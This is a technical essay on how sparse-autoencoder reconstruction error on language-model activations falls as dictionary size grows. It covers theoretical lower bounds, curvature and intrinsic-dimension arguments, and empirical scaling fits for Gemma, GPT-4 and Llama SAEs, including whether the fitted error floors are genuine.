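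In Gemma 2 2B, one active atom for every five dimensions means about 460 active atoms. With that many active, a dictionary of about 125,000 atoms, and possibly fewer, could represent almost any vector to within 10%, so good reconstruction is no evidence that the activations are structured. The same accuracy with 50 active atoms would be very strong evidence of structure, because a dictionary of a million atoms has less than one chance in 10⁸⁴⁰ of reproducing a random vector that well.

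### Typical vectors are almost as hard as the worst

In high dimensions, typical vectors on a sphere are hardly any easier to approximate than the worst one, so the difficulty is not limited to rare vectors that a model might never produce. The area argument implies this, since it limits the fraction of the sphere that a dictionary can approximate well enough. Mulayoff and Michaeli also prove that a distribution with no preferred direction is the hardest to design a dictionary for. For any other distribution, some dictionary of the same size succeeds at least as often.

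The average error has a lower bound of its own, which Fletcher, Rangan and colleagues (2006), in *Denoising by Sparse Approximation*, derived from rate-distortion theory. This branch of information theory determines how many bits it takes to store a signal to a given accuracy. Their proof imagines a storage scheme for Gaussian noise, meaning vectors whose coordinates are independent draws from a bell curve. The scheme first records which k atoms are active, which takes at most log₂ of "N choose k" bits, and then spends b more bits on the position within their subspace. Its total squared error is the error of the sparse approximation plus the error from rounding the position. Shannon's theory gives a minimum for the total, because Gaussian noise is the hardest signal to compress, and a maximum for the rounding error. Subtracting one from the other leaves a minimum for the sparse approximation,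 and choosing b well gives

$$\text{average } \varepsilon^2 \;\ge\; \frac{c\,(1-k/d)}{1-c\,k/d}, \qquad c = \binom{N}{k}^{-2/(d-k)}\left(\frac{k}{d}\right)^{k/(d-k)}.$$

Akçakaya and Tarokh use a quite different argument in *Performance Bounds on Sparse Representations Using Redundant Frames*. They measure areas on the sphere and reach an expression of the same form in the limit of high dimension. They work with complex numbers, each of which counts as two real ones, so the exponent −2/(d − k) becomes −1/(d − k).

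For d = 2,304, the formula gives these minimum values for the average unexplained share of pure noise:

| Active atoms k | N = 16,384 | N = 1 million | N = 34 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 68% | 56% | 48% |
| 100 | 49% | 33% | 24% |
| 300 | 15% | 4% | 1.5% |

With k = 50 active atoms out of N = 1 million, a dictionary leaves at least 56% of the average vector unexplained, nearly the same as the bound for the worst vector. Increasing k helps far more than increasing N. These bounds are minimums, and nobody has shown that a dictionary can reach them at these sizes. With a million atoms, the block construction would leave about 70% of a typical vector unexplained at k = 48 and about 14% at k = 288.

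The choice of atoms makes little difference when the data has no structure to learn, so training a dictionary on pure noise should help little. Fletcher and colleagues ran simulations in 4 to 100 dimensions with one or two active atoms, using random dictionaries and, in the smaller cases, dictionaries whose atoms were as far apart as possible. The errors followed the slope of the bound, and both kinds of dictionary gave similar results. A second version of their theorem replaces the number of available subspaces with the entropy of the choice among them, which is lower when some combinations of atoms are much more common than others. A dictionary that uses its atoms unevenly therefore has a higher minimum error on noise than the table shows.

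Jeong and Kim (2009), in *Sparse Linear Representation*, prove that the average-case bound is tight when the dictionary grows exponentially with d and k stays fixed. Their method subtracts the atom nearest to the vector, then repeats this on the remainder with the same dictionary. Each step reduces the squared error by the same factor. They conclude that every signal is sparse if the dictionary is exponentially large, however small the exponent. The theorem requires a dictionary in which, for any vector, a single atom can remove a fixed share of the squared length. Removing even 10% in 2,304 dimensions would require about 10⁵³ atoms.

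### The Gaussian-noise experiment

Solving the first formula of this section for the error shows how it should fall as a dictionary grows while k stays fixed:

$$\varepsilon^2 \;\propto\; N^{-2k/(d-k)}.$$

Gao and colleagues tested this by training SAEs of increasing size on random Gaussian vectors with d = 768 and k = 32. The error fell as N to the power −0.04. The theoretical exponent for the best dictionaries at these values is −64/736, or about −0.087, which is more than twice as steep. Halving the error takes about 2,900 times as many atoms at the theoretical rate and tens of millions of times as many at the measured rate.

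The two results do not contradict each other, because the theorem is about the best k atoms for each vector and an SAE has to choose them in one pass. A rough calculation suggests that this accounts for most of the difference. Suppose that the atoms are random and that the encoder takes the k atoms that individually match the vector best. If each has cosine t with the vector and their remaining parts are unrelated, the best sum of them with equal weights leaves

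$$\varepsilon^2 \approx \frac{1-t^2}{1+(k-1)\,t^2}.$$

The value of t² grows only with the logarithm of N. Going from 32,768 atoms to about a million reduces the unexplained share from 67% to 57%, which corresponds to an exponent of about −0.05. Over the same range, the bound for the best choice falls from 43% to 32%. A better search would find atoms whose unwanted parts cancel, but an encoder that scores each atom separately cannot take this cancellation into account. It also could not use the block dictionary properly, since the k highest-scoring atoms might include several from one block and none from another.

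Imperfect training may account for the rest. The restriction to non-negative coefficients cannot explain it, because adding the negative of each atom only doubles N, which changes the size of the error but not the exponent.

Gao and colleagues report an exponent of about −0.26 for activations of GPT-2 small, a language model of similar dimension. This is three times as steep as the theory allows for noise at k = 32 and more than six times as steep as their own result for noise. The comparison depends on k, because with 88 active atoms the theory would also allow −0.26 for noise. But at a k near 32, an SAE could not improve this fast on arbitrary vectors, so much of what it reconstructs must be structure.

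They ran the noise experiment to explain why their error curves on real activations fitted much better with a constant added (the floor). They had expected the error to fall towards zero, because an arbitrarily large dictionary can reproduce any vector. They hypothesized that activations contain components with varying degrees of structure, and that the least structured ones improve most slowly. With an exponent of −0.04, the error on pure noise falls by only about 24% when the dictionary grows a thousandfold, so such a component would look much like a constant on a graph covering a few dictionary sizes.

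### Noise, or computation that nobody has understood

Short sums of atoms can describe activations almost completely only if the activations occupy a small part of their space. Sparse coding depends on this, and the exponent for GPT-2 small suggests that it is at least partly true. But any component that spreads evenly over all directions is still subject to a limit, even if the rest of the activation is perfectly structured, because Fletcher and colleagues prove a version of their bound for noise added to an arbitrary fixed vector. With d = 2,304, k = 50 and a million atoms, at least 55% of the squared length of the noise remains unexplained. If noise made up a tenth of an activation's squared length, at least about 5.5% of the total would remain unexplained. In practice the figure would be closer to 10%, because the active atoms would mostly describe the structured part, and 50 atoms chosen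 without regard to the noise capture only 2.2% of the noise.

Leaving out the noise may be right. Engineers use sparse approximation to remove noise from signals, which works because atoms that suit the signal represent noise inefficiently. If the unstructured part of an activation has no effect on what the model does, an SAE that drops it has denoised the activation, and an explanation without it could still be complete in every way that matters.

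Harmless noise can still hide weak features. For k = 1 and random atoms in high dimensions, Fletcher and colleagues find a critical signal-to-noise ratio below which some unrelated atom almost always matches the noisy vector better than the correct one. The ratio is approximately N^(2/d) − 1, which for d = 2,304 is 1.2% with a million atoms and 1.5% with 34 million. A feature whose squared length is less than about a hundredth of the noise's would then go undetected even if the dictionary contained the right atom, and a larger dictionary would raise the threshold slightly. Their proof does not cover larger k.

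The unstructured component may instead be part of the computation. Fixed weights compute a language model's activations from the text, so apart from rounding errors the activations contain no noise in the ordinary sense. "Unstructured" here means only that short sums of atoms describe the component badly. Such a component could fill hundreds of dimensions evenly and still carry information that later layers easily use, just as an encrypted message looks random to anyone without the key. Engels and colleagues consider the possibility of such dense components a concern for the more ambitious aims of interpretability.

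Gao and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4's activations with SAE reconstructions damaged the model as much as losing 90% of its training compute would. This is some evidence that at least part of what SAEs omit affects performance. But the replacement removes everything the dictionary missed, including structured features it had not learned, so the result does not show whether the unstructured part caused any of the damage.

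## Does curvature leave an error that no dictionary can remove?

The requirements for arbitrary activations are much too pessimistic if real activations lie on a thin set. Such a set may curve through hundreds of dimensions, but a point can move within it in only m independent directions, and m largely determines how fast the error falls as the dictionary grows. For the Gemma 2 layers with the widest range of dictionary sizes, Zaher and colleagues estimate m at about 15 to 26, so the examples below use m = 20. (Their method, which compares distances between neighbouring points, tends to underestimate high dimensions.) Any k atoms span a flat subspace, which cannot match a curved set exactly if its dimension is low. The resulting error might shrink to zero as atoms are added to the dictionary, or some of it might be permanent.

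### Covering a curved set with points and with flats

The crudest method is to place M points on the set and replace each activation with the nearest one. Each point then serves a cell of some radius r, whose volume is proportional to $r^m$. The cells fill the set when $M r^m$ is about equal to its volume, so r shrinks like $M^{-1/m}$ and

$$\text{squared error} \;\propto\; r^2 \;\propto\; M^{-2/m}.$$

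*Learning Manifolds with K-Means and K-Flats* (Canas, Poggio and Rosasco, 2012) obtains this rate for k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, on smooth sets. The rate does not depend on d, the dimension of the surrounding space. For m = 20, halving the error takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many points. If the data fill a 20-dimensional cube evenly, a million points leave roughly a fifth of the variance unexplained, and a billion leave roughly a tenth.

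Flats do better. A tangent flat touches the set at one point and extends in the same m directions as the set does there. To see how far the set departs from it, follow a path that leaves the point y in the direction u:

$$x(t) = y + t\,u + \tfrac{1}{2}t^2 q(u) + \text{smaller terms}.$$

The flat contains the first two terms. The vector q(u) is perpendicular to the flat, and its length is at most the curvature κ. At distance t the set is therefore about ½κt² from the flat, or less. Squaring this and putting in the cell radius gives an error of order at most

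$$\kappa^2 M^{-4/m}.$$

On a circle of radius 1, replacing an activation with the chosen point 0.1 away gives a squared error of 1%, while approximating it with the tangent line at that point gives 0.0025%. For m = 20, halving the error now takes only 32 times as many flats. Canas and colleagues prove this rate as an upper bound on the error. In their bound, κ is a kind of average over the whole set, so a small region that bends sharply adds little to the average error, even if the flats approximate its activations badly.

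The faster rate may also appear only when M is very large. The quadratic formula holds only close to the point of contact, and the proof assumes that every cell is small enough for it to apply. In 20 dimensions the radius of a cell shrinks like $M^{-1/20}$, so with a million cells, each is still about half as wide as the set.

### When a sparse autoencoder behaves like points or like flats

One active atom with a free coefficient reaches every point on a ray. If a feature's activations all have about the same length, this is hardly better than reaching a single point, and the error follows the slower rate. A feature of intrinsic dimension m has m-dimensional tangent flats, which generally do not pass through the origin. A subspace that contains one therefore needs m + 1 dimensions, one to reach the flat and m to move within it. This means the faster rate applies only when the feature has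 about m + 1 active atoms to itself. With fewer than that but more than one, the rate lies in between. A rough calculation for m = 20 and 11 active atoms suggests that halving the error takes a dictionary about 180 times as large.

These rates are stated for flats, but they also apply to atoms. *Randomized linear algebra for model reduction. Part II* (2019), a paper about compressing simulations, shows that a dictionary of rM vectors with r active does at least as well as any M subspaces of dimension r. So (m + 1)M atoms can replace M flats. Neighbouring flats can also share atoms. If the atoms are spread over the set, the m + 1 atoms around an activation are the corners of a small flat patch, and a non-negative combination of them is close to the activation.

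More active atoms reduce the error further. A set of intrinsic dimension m can bend in at most m(m + 1)/2 independent directions at any point. If the active atoms span both these and the tangent directions, only an error of third order in t remains. Once k reaches the span dimension p, curvature no longer leaves an error, because p active atoms from a dictionary of p + 1 can reproduce every point in the span exactly, even with non-negative coefficients. The circle with three atoms and two active is the case p = 2.

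| Active atoms serving the feature | What they can match | Squared error | Growth in N that halves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a point | N^(−2/m) | 1,024 times |
| m + 1 = 21 | a tangent flat | N^(−4/m) | 32 times |
| about m + m(m + 1)/2 = 230 | the flat and every direction of bending | N^(−6/m) | 10 times |
| p | the whole span | 0 | none needed |

The numbers in the table, which are for m = 20 and a span dimension above 230, describe what a dictionary could do, but training may produce something else. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle. Three atoms are enough to reconstruct the circle exactly, but larger SAEs divided it into shorter arcs, and the loss kept falling until there were dozens of atoms. The penalty on coefficients explains at least part of this. The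 coefficients needed to reproduce a point midway between two atoms add up to 2 if the atoms are 120° apart, but only 1.08 if they are 45° apart. Training can therefore favour point-like behaviour even where a flat would be exact.

When the distance from the centre instead varied between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs did not divide up the set, and the loss levelled off early. The rates above do not predict this, since an atom's coefficient can adjust to the length of the activation. The encoder may be the cause, because its threshold for each atom is fixed and it has trouble separating short vectors that point straight at the atom from long ones that point somewhat away from it.

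### Does the error persist in an infinite dictionary?

In an appendix to *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher and colleagues argue that curvature leaves a residual that does not vanish even when the atoms become dense on the set. They fix k below m + m(m + 1)/2, a condition that holds at k = 50 for the Gemma layers mentioned above. A sum of k atoms then lies in a flat subspace that cannot contain all the directions in which the set bends. The set departs from this subspace by an amount proportional to the curvature times the squared size of the neighbourhood.

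The last step fails because the size of the neighbourhood is not fixed. As the atoms become dense, the distance from each activation to the nearest atoms goes to zero, and the second-order term goes to zero with it. For m = 20 and 21 active atoms, each 32-fold increase in N can halve the error, and this can continue indefinitely. Even a single active atom is enough in the limit, as *Deep Neural Network Approximation Theory* (2019) notes for any dense dictionary. A limit on search depth would not repair the argument for a permanent floor, because that argument is about an infinite dictionary and the limit allows only finitely many atoms at fixed k.

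The paper's conclusion is more careful than its appendix. The conclusion describes the "geometric wall" as a residual that grows with curvature and that extra width "reduces only slowly over the widths we can train". It leaves open whether the residual persists at infinite width in real models. The paper also avoids treating the error of the largest dictionaries in its synthetic experiment as the infinite-width limit. A trained SAE could still have an error floor because its encoder may never find the best atoms, but that floor would not follow from the curvature of the activations.

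A permanent floor does exist under one restriction that Dũng and colleagues discuss, which is that the approximation must vary continuously with the point. ReLU SAEs satisfy it, since a small change in the activation changes the reconstruction only slightly. Suppose that such an SAE never uses more than k atoms, and that the activations include a flat disc of radius ρ and dimension m > k. Then some point of the disc has an error of at least ρ, however many atoms there are. The proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem:

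1. Project the reconstructions onto the plane of the disc, which cannot increase any error.
2. If every error were smaller than ρ, Brouwer's theorem would imply that the projected reconstructions fill a small m-dimensional ball around the centre of the disc.
3. But the reconstructions lie in a collection of pieces of dimension at most k, and these cannot fill a ball of higher dimension.

The disc is flat, so this floor does not come from curvature. It applies to the error at the worst point, and the average error could still approach zero if the bad reconstructions are confined to narrow strips where the SAE switches from one group of atoms to another. The argument does not cover TopK and JumpReLU encoders, which can be discontinuous at such places. It also does not limit an SAE with 50 active atoms on a set with m = 20, although it could matter for a feature with only a few active atoms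 devoted to it.

### A rate slow enough to act as a limit

One can defend a claim about the rate at which the error falls as the dictionary grows. Suppose a dictionary of a million atoms leaves 10% unexplained and the goal is 1%. For m = 20, the point-like rate requires 10¹⁰ times as many atoms, or 10¹⁶ in total, and the flat-like rate requires 10⁵ times as many, or 10¹¹. The Gemma Scope dictionaries with about a million atoms were trained on 16 billion tokens, so even the smaller of these two dictionaries would have more atoms than Gemma Scope had training tokens.

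Canas and colleagues study this shortage of data. Using more points lowers the best achievable error, but the algorithm then has to estimate more points from the same sample. When they choose M to balance the two effects, the error they can guarantee falls with the number of samples n like $n^{-1/(m+2)}$ for points and $n^{-2/(m+4)}$ for flats. For m = 20, halving the guaranteed error takes about 4 million times as much data with points and 4,096 times as much with flats. These are upper bounds on the error, so an algorithm may do better in practice.

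With too little data, a larger dictionary can have a larger error on new data. Their example is a sphere of dimension 100 with only two training samples, which are almost certainly nearly perpendicular. A dictionary with one point midway between the samples has an average squared error of about 1.5 on new data. A dictionary with a point on each sample fits the training data perfectly but has an error of about 2 on new data. Their simulations on a 19-dimensional sphere showed the same effect. Unless the training set was large, the error on new data first fell and then rose as M increased.

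Such a slow decline can be mistaken for a floor, as can the error on pure noise. For a component with m = 40 that follows the point-like rate, the error falls by only 19% when the dictionary grows 64-fold.

### What counting cannot rule out

Counting subspaces gave strong lower bounds for arbitrary activations, but it rules out almost nothing for thin sets. Suppose a set of size 1 with m = 20 bends away from its tangent flats as sharply as a unit sphere does. Keeping the squared error below 1% requires cells of radius about 0.45, and so about 10⁷ flats, ignoring constants. With ten times the curvature, the number of flats rises to about 10¹⁷. A dictionary of a million atoms with 50 active at a time has about 10²³⁵ subspaces. If these could all be placed freely, the rate for flats would allow a squared error of around 10⁻⁴⁷, far below the rounding error in the activations.

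This count does not account for the atoms that the subspaces share. It implies that 70 atoms would be enough, since there are 1.6 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose 50 of them. But 70 atoms span at most 70 dimensions, so they would poorly approximate a set that bends through a thousand dimensions.

No single correction to the count works for every set, because for some sets the count is exact. *Randomized linear algebra for model reduction. Part II* gives the example of all sums of k vectors chosen from N independent ones. A dictionary of those N vectors represents this set perfectly, while a library of separate subspaces needs one subspace for each of the "N choose k" combinations. How much the count overstates what a dictionary can represent therefore depends on the set's shape, which m and κ alone do not determine.

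Other results show that a dictionary of moderate size can be enough. Mulayoff and Michaeli's upper bound applies to any set within a given span, however sharply it curves. Suppose that the features span 150 dimensions and that all 50 active atoms serve them. Reducing the unexplained share to 1% then takes at most about 340,000 atoms, fewer than many existing dictionaries have. Applying Mulayoff and Michaeli's block construction directly lowers this to 30,000, since 600 atoms are more than enough for each of 50 three-dimensional blocks. Curvature can make a large dictionary necessary only if the set also spans many more dimensions than there are active atoms. At this accuracy, each further 50 dimensions multiply the bound by about ten.

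### Features that share the active atoms

It is unrealistic to assume that all 50 active atoms serve one group of features. Michaud and colleagues model an activation as a sum of features, each in its own subspace, with most features absent from any given token. *Randomized linear algebra for model reduction. Part II* proves that if separate dictionaries approximate the parts of a sum, the combined dictionary approximates the whole sum, and the errors, the dictionary sizes N and the numbers of active atoms k add up. An absent feature needs no active atoms, so the total k includes only the features present in a token, while the total N includes every feature that ever occurs.

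An intrinsic dimension of 20 might come from ten features that each vary in two ways. Covering the set of complete activations with points would then take 1,024 times as many points to halve the error. A dictionary that gives each feature its own atoms needs only twice as many atoms, because each feature keeps the rate for m = 2. This requires only ten active atoms, one per feature. With 30 active atoms, three per feature, every feature could achieve the rate for flats.

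The difficulty arises because the k active atoms must be divided among all the features present. Consider features that each fill 15 dimensions evenly, again with k = 50 and 1% allowed to remain unexplained. If ten are present, each can have five active atoms, and fewer than 3,000 atoms per feature are enough. If 25 are present, each can have only two, and by the area argument for arbitrary vectors, each feature needs at least 4.5 million atoms. For a model with 10,000 such features, the total rises from at most 30 million atoms to at least 45 billion, assuming that no two features use the same atom. Thin, curved features would need fewer, but they also lose the faster rate when each has fewer than m + 1 active atoms.

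## How does reconstruction error fall as real dictionaries grow?

The rates derived so far hold for the best dictionary of each size, which training may not find. To see what training achieves, researchers train SAEs of several sizes on the same activations and fit a curve to their errors. Later studies start from the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to the errors of TopK SAEs trained on GPT-4 activations.

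### A power law plus a constant

They took activations from a layer five sixths of the way through the model and trained each SAE until its error had almost stopped falling. The share of the variance left unexplained followed

$$L(N,k) = A(k)\,N^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k),$$

with

$$A(k) = e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}, \qquad \alpha(k) = 0.017 + 0.042\ln k, \qquad B(k) = e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}.$$

The exponent α(k) sets how fast the first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. It rises with k, so extra atoms help more when more atoms can be active. A(k), which sets the size of the first term, also rises with k, but in any dictionary of more than about 500 atoms the larger exponent more than offsets this. B(k) is the error that remains however large the dictionary grows.

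With k = 50 active atoms, the exponent is 0.18, so halving the first term takes a dictionary about 46 times as large. The floor is 19% of the variance. The formula gives an unexplained share of 33% with a million atoms, more than half of it from the floor, and 23% with a billion. Doubling k lowers the floor by only 6% of its value.

The formula applies only to small k, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches d. It also excludes the 16-million-atom dictionary, which Gao and colleagues lacked the compute to train to convergence. It describes one layer of one model. Within the GPT-4 family, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their exponents were worse.

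### What the remaining error consists of

Engels and colleagues studied the error vector, x − x̂, for SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations from ordinary text, used 150,000 of them to fit the matrix that best predicts the error from the activation, and tested it on the rest. The matrix's predictions accounted for between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. They call the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error. A large linear error suggests that the SAE consistently misses certain directions.

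They then compared dictionaries of different sizes with about 60 active atoms at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The nonlinear error stayed at roughly the same share of the variance as the dictionaries grew, so nearly all of the improvement came from the linear part. A power law with a constant fitted the total error, and the constant lay above the nonlinear error. From this they divided the error into three parts:

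- **Absent features** are the part that should disappear as the dictionary grows, according to the fitted curve.
- **Linear error** is the predictable part that should remain at any size.
- **Nonlinear error** is the part that no linear function of the activation predicts.

The boundary between absent features and linear error depends entirely on extrapolating the curve. The observed nonlinear error stayed constant as dictionaries grew at the middle layer of each Gemma model, but it fell somewhat at four other layers, which had few SAEs to compare.

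To check that the split was meaningful, Engels and colleagues took an SAE whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal and trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of it unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and its atoms scored about five percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. This fits their view that the nonlinear error contains fewer features that an SAE could still learn, although the differences are small. Both parts of the error raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part isn't harmless noise.

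The name "nonlinear error" can mislead. The error is the activation minus the reconstruction, so the part of the error that no linear map predicts is, apart from its sign, the part of the reconstruction that no linear map predicts. An SAE that ignored its input and always gave the same output would have no nonlinear error. Nonlinear error therefore reflects the thresholds in the encoder as well as any structure in the activations. But it can never exceed the total error, so if it did stay constant as N grew, the total error could not fall below that constant.

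Enlarging a dictionary lowers its average error but does little to change which tokens are hardest to reconstruct. Engels and colleagues found that they could predict a larger SAE's error on each token well by multiplying a smaller SAE's error by the same constant for every token.

### Measuring the shape of the activations

If curvature and intrinsic dimension limit the error, layers with different geometry should improve at different rates. Zaher and colleagues tested this on 844 SAEs from Gemma Scope, which cover all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 of Gemma 2 9B. For each layer they estimated how fast the error fell with N at k = 50. They measured the geometry on 50,000 activations per layer and the error on another 50,000 from different documents, using four geometric measures:

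1. **Intrinsic dimension** comes from comparing each activation's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a curve the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first, but on a 20-dimensional set it is only about 3.5% farther.
2. **Multi-scale curvature** compares small and large neighbourhoods. The method fits a flat of about m dimensions to the 30 nearest neighbours and another to the 200 nearest, and records how much more of the variance lies outside the larger one. On a curved set, a flat fits worse as the neighbourhood grows.
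3. **Tangent variation** is the average angle between the flats fitted at neighbouring points, expressed as a squared sine.
4. **Heterogeneity** is the spread of the estimated intrinsic dimension within a neighbourhood.

Curvature was the best single predictor of the exponent. To test each predictor, Zaher and colleagues fitted a straight line to all layers but one and used it to predict the exponent of the layer left out. They measured accuracy with R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is about as good as guessing the average. Curvature had an R² of 0.98 for the 2B model and 0.87 for the 9B model, compared with 0.82 and 0.74 for intrinsic dimension. A line fitted to one model's curvature also predicted the other model's exponents, with an R² of at least 0.92.

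These scores are less impressive than they look, because neighbouring layers have nearly the same exponent, so almost any quantity that varies smoothly across layers can predict a missing layer's exponent. A harder test leaves out a block of six to eleven consecutive layers, along with the layers next to it. The table compares geometry with formulas that use only a layer's depth.

| Predictor of the exponent | 2B, all layers fitted | 2B, blocks left out | 9B, all layers fitted | 9B, blocks left out |
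|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, cubic polynomial | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Depth, cubic spline | 0.99 | −1.16 | 0.99 | −0.86 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Curvature and intrinsic dimension | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Geometry predicts the exponent clearly better than polynomials and splines do when whole blocks of layers are missing. But polynomials and splines are weak baselines here because they extrapolate badly, and any property measured at the missing layers would have an advantage over them. When Zaher and colleagues removed the smooth trend with depth, geometry could not predict the remaining variation, though little remained. The result shows that geometry and the exponent vary together through the network, but not that one causes the other.

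The curvature measure can also be high for data that has no curvature. Thirty neighbours can spread out in at most 30 directions, so a 20-dimensional flat captures most of their variance even if they are pure noise. Two hundred neighbours can spread out in far more. A rough calculation for Gaussian noise in 2,304 dimensions puts 17% of the variance outside the flat for 30 neighbours and 45% for 200, which would count as substantial curvature. The measure that predicts the exponent so well in Gemma may therefore partly reflect unstructured content rather than bending.

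### Synthetic sets with known curvature

In real models the geometric measures rise and fall together. To separate them, Zaher and colleagues generated 150 sets in a 128-dimensional space, choosing intrinsic dimension and curvature independently. Each set consists of the points

$$x(z) = Uz + \frac{a}{\sqrt{256}} \sum_{j=1}^{256} v_j \cos(w_j \cdot z + \phi_j),$$

where z ranges over an m-dimensional cube. The matrix U places the cube flat in the larger space, and the sum adds 256 waves with random directions, frequencies and phases. The number a controls how strongly they bend it. Thirteen sets had a = 0 and were exactly flat. For the others a lay between about 0.3 and 5, and m ranged from 4 to 16.

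They trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 and between 256 and 4,096 atoms on every set, using the same stopping rule throughout. The analysis covers the 113 curved sets with m of at least 7, because for smaller m the 32 active atoms could span all the tangent and bending directions. Intrinsic dimension alone accounted for 82% of the variation in the rate at which the error fell, and curvature for 9%. But curvature accounted for 51% of the variation in the largest dictionary's error, and intrinsic dimension for 23%. The SAEs reconstructed the flat sets almost perfectly.

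This is much better evidence about causes than the comparison of layers, and m affects the rate as the covering arguments predict. The role of curvature is less clear, because increasing a bends the set more sharply but also moves more of the variance out of the flat cube and into the other dimensions. A flat set spans at most 16 dimensions, fewer than the number of active atoms, while a curved one can span all 128. The larger error could come from the extra dimensions as much as from curvature itself.

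The conditions were also far easier than in a language model. One atom was active for every four dimensions, compared with one for every 46 in Gemma 2 2B at k = 50. Under the bound of Fletcher and colleagues, 4,096 atoms could leave as little as about 1% of pure noise unexplained in this setting, whereas a million atoms would leave at least 56% unexplained in Gemma.

### New measurements on Llama and Qwen

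*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) studies how many different activations are needed to train an SAE. Its experiments also show how the error falls with N at a middle layer of Llama-3.1 8B. The SAEs in the table had 32 active atoms on average and were trained on 1.28 billion tokens. The last column gives the exponent of a power law through the errors at each size and the one before it.

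| Atoms N | Unexplained share | Exponent since previous size |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 34.7% | |
| 32,000 | 31.9% | 0.12 |
| 64,000 | 29.7% | 0.10 |
| 128,000 | 28.0% | 0.08 |

A power law without a floor, fitted over the whole range, has an exponent of about 0.10. But the decline slows at every step, which is what a floor would produce. Koriagin and colleagues fitted a formula with a floor to the 96 runs of their main experiment, all at this layer, and got a floor of 24% and an exponent of 0.49. The two formulas fit similar data, but their predictions for larger dictionaries are very different. Without a floor, about three billion atoms would reduce the unexplained share to 10%, which no dictionary could reach at this sparsity if the floor is 24%. A dictionary of 16 million atoms would be enough to distinguish them, since the predicted share is 17% without a floor and at least 24% with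 one.

Incomplete training could also explain the slowdown. Doubling the training from 640 million tokens improved the smallest dictionary by 0.1 percentage points, the second largest by 0.35 and the largest by 0.9, so the two largest were probably undertrained. If further training gave them another 0.4 and 1.1 points, all four dictionaries would lie on a single power law with no floor. The formula's term for limited data should correct for some of this, but the formula extrapolated less accurately to large dictionaries with too little training. Each configuration was also trained only once.

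The fitted exponent depends heavily on the error floor fitted with it. Over the same dictionary sizes and at k = 32, the GPT-4 formula of Gao and colleagues gives an average decline with an exponent of 0.09, almost the same as for Llama. Yet the exponent in the formula is 0.16 for GPT-4 and 0.49 for Llama. Comparing these directly would wrongly suggest that Llama's activations are far easier to learn.

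The error floor also depends on the sparsity and the set of activations. In one of the Llama experiments, an SAE with 32,000 atoms, about 100 of them active, explained 76.3% of the variance. This was slightly more than the fitted limit for an infinite dictionary with 32 active atoms, though some of the gain may come from the SAE's JumpReLU design. With 32 active, 32,000 atoms left 28% of the variance unexplained on Python code and 33% on mathematical text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained for a single domain explained about 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs across all sparsities. Model size may matter too. In the Qwen3 family, dictionaries of 32,000 atoms explained 79.6% of the variance for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 74.3% for the 8-billion-parameter one, but one dictionary size per model is not enough to estimate how fast error falls as the dictionary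 grows.

### A slow decline can look like a floor

A fitted curve can have a floor even when the error it describes does not. Suppose the error is the sum of two components that both keep falling toward zero as the dictionary grows. At 16,384 atoms, the first is 15% of the variance and falls with an exponent of 0.40. The second is 20% and falls with an exponent of 0.04, the rate measured for SAEs on pure noise. A formula with a floor of 14.4% and an exponent of 0.32 matches the total error at 16,384, 131,072 and about a million atoms.

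| Atoms N | True error, no floor | Fitted formula with floor |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| 131,072 | 24.9% | 24.9% |
| 1 million | 19.8% | 19.8% |
| 16 million | 16.1% | 16.6% |
| 1 billion | 13.0% | 14.9% |
| 1 trillion | 9.7% | 14.4% |

Between 16,384 and a million atoms, the two curves differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, so small random variation between training runs could hide the gap. Showing that the floor does not exist would require much larger dictionaries.

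Researchers fitting scaling laws to language model loss have met the same difficulty. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fitted the same runs with one power law and with a sum of two, and adding the second lowered the estimated floor from 1.042 to 0.106. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two for a family of six models. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), independent estimates of the floor varied wildly even though each used 128 training runs, and the paper describes them as unreliable until the curve has begun to level off.

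There is much less evidence for floors in Gemma. Zaher and colleagues estimated floors at only six layers, three in each model, because most layers have only two dictionary sizes, which is too few to estimate a floor. Within each model, ranking the layers by floor gave the same order as ranking them by curvature or by intrinsic dimension. With three layers per model, the floors would match the order of a given measure in both models by chance one time in 36.

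Two features of the data push these estimates towards a floor. Gemma Scope's largest dictionaries were trained on only about a quarter of the roughly 60 billion tokens they would have needed to converge, so their errors are probably too high. Zaher and colleagues also discarded 19 of 212 data points before fitting the curves, mostly from the two largest dictionary sizes. Some had errors that rose with N, which no formula of this kind allows, but their exclusion rules also removed points where the decline sped up. Random variation around a plain power law would make the decline speed up in some places and slow down in others, so removing only the points where it speeds up leaves a curve that seems to flatten.

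They did compare the formula with a sum of two power laws, and the formula with the floor scored better on a standard statistical criterion at five of the six layers. But the criterion penalises extra parameters, so when two curves are as close as those in the table, the simpler one will score better whether or not the floor is real.

### Measured exponents and the theoretical rates

The intrinsic dimension m ranges from 15 to 26 across the six layers. For these dimensions, covering the set with points gives an exponent of 2/m, or 0.08 to 0.13, and covering it with tangent flats gives 4/m, or 0.15 to 0.27. The measured exponents at the three layers of Gemma 2 2B are 0.12 to 0.23 without a floor and 0.38 to 0.40 with one.

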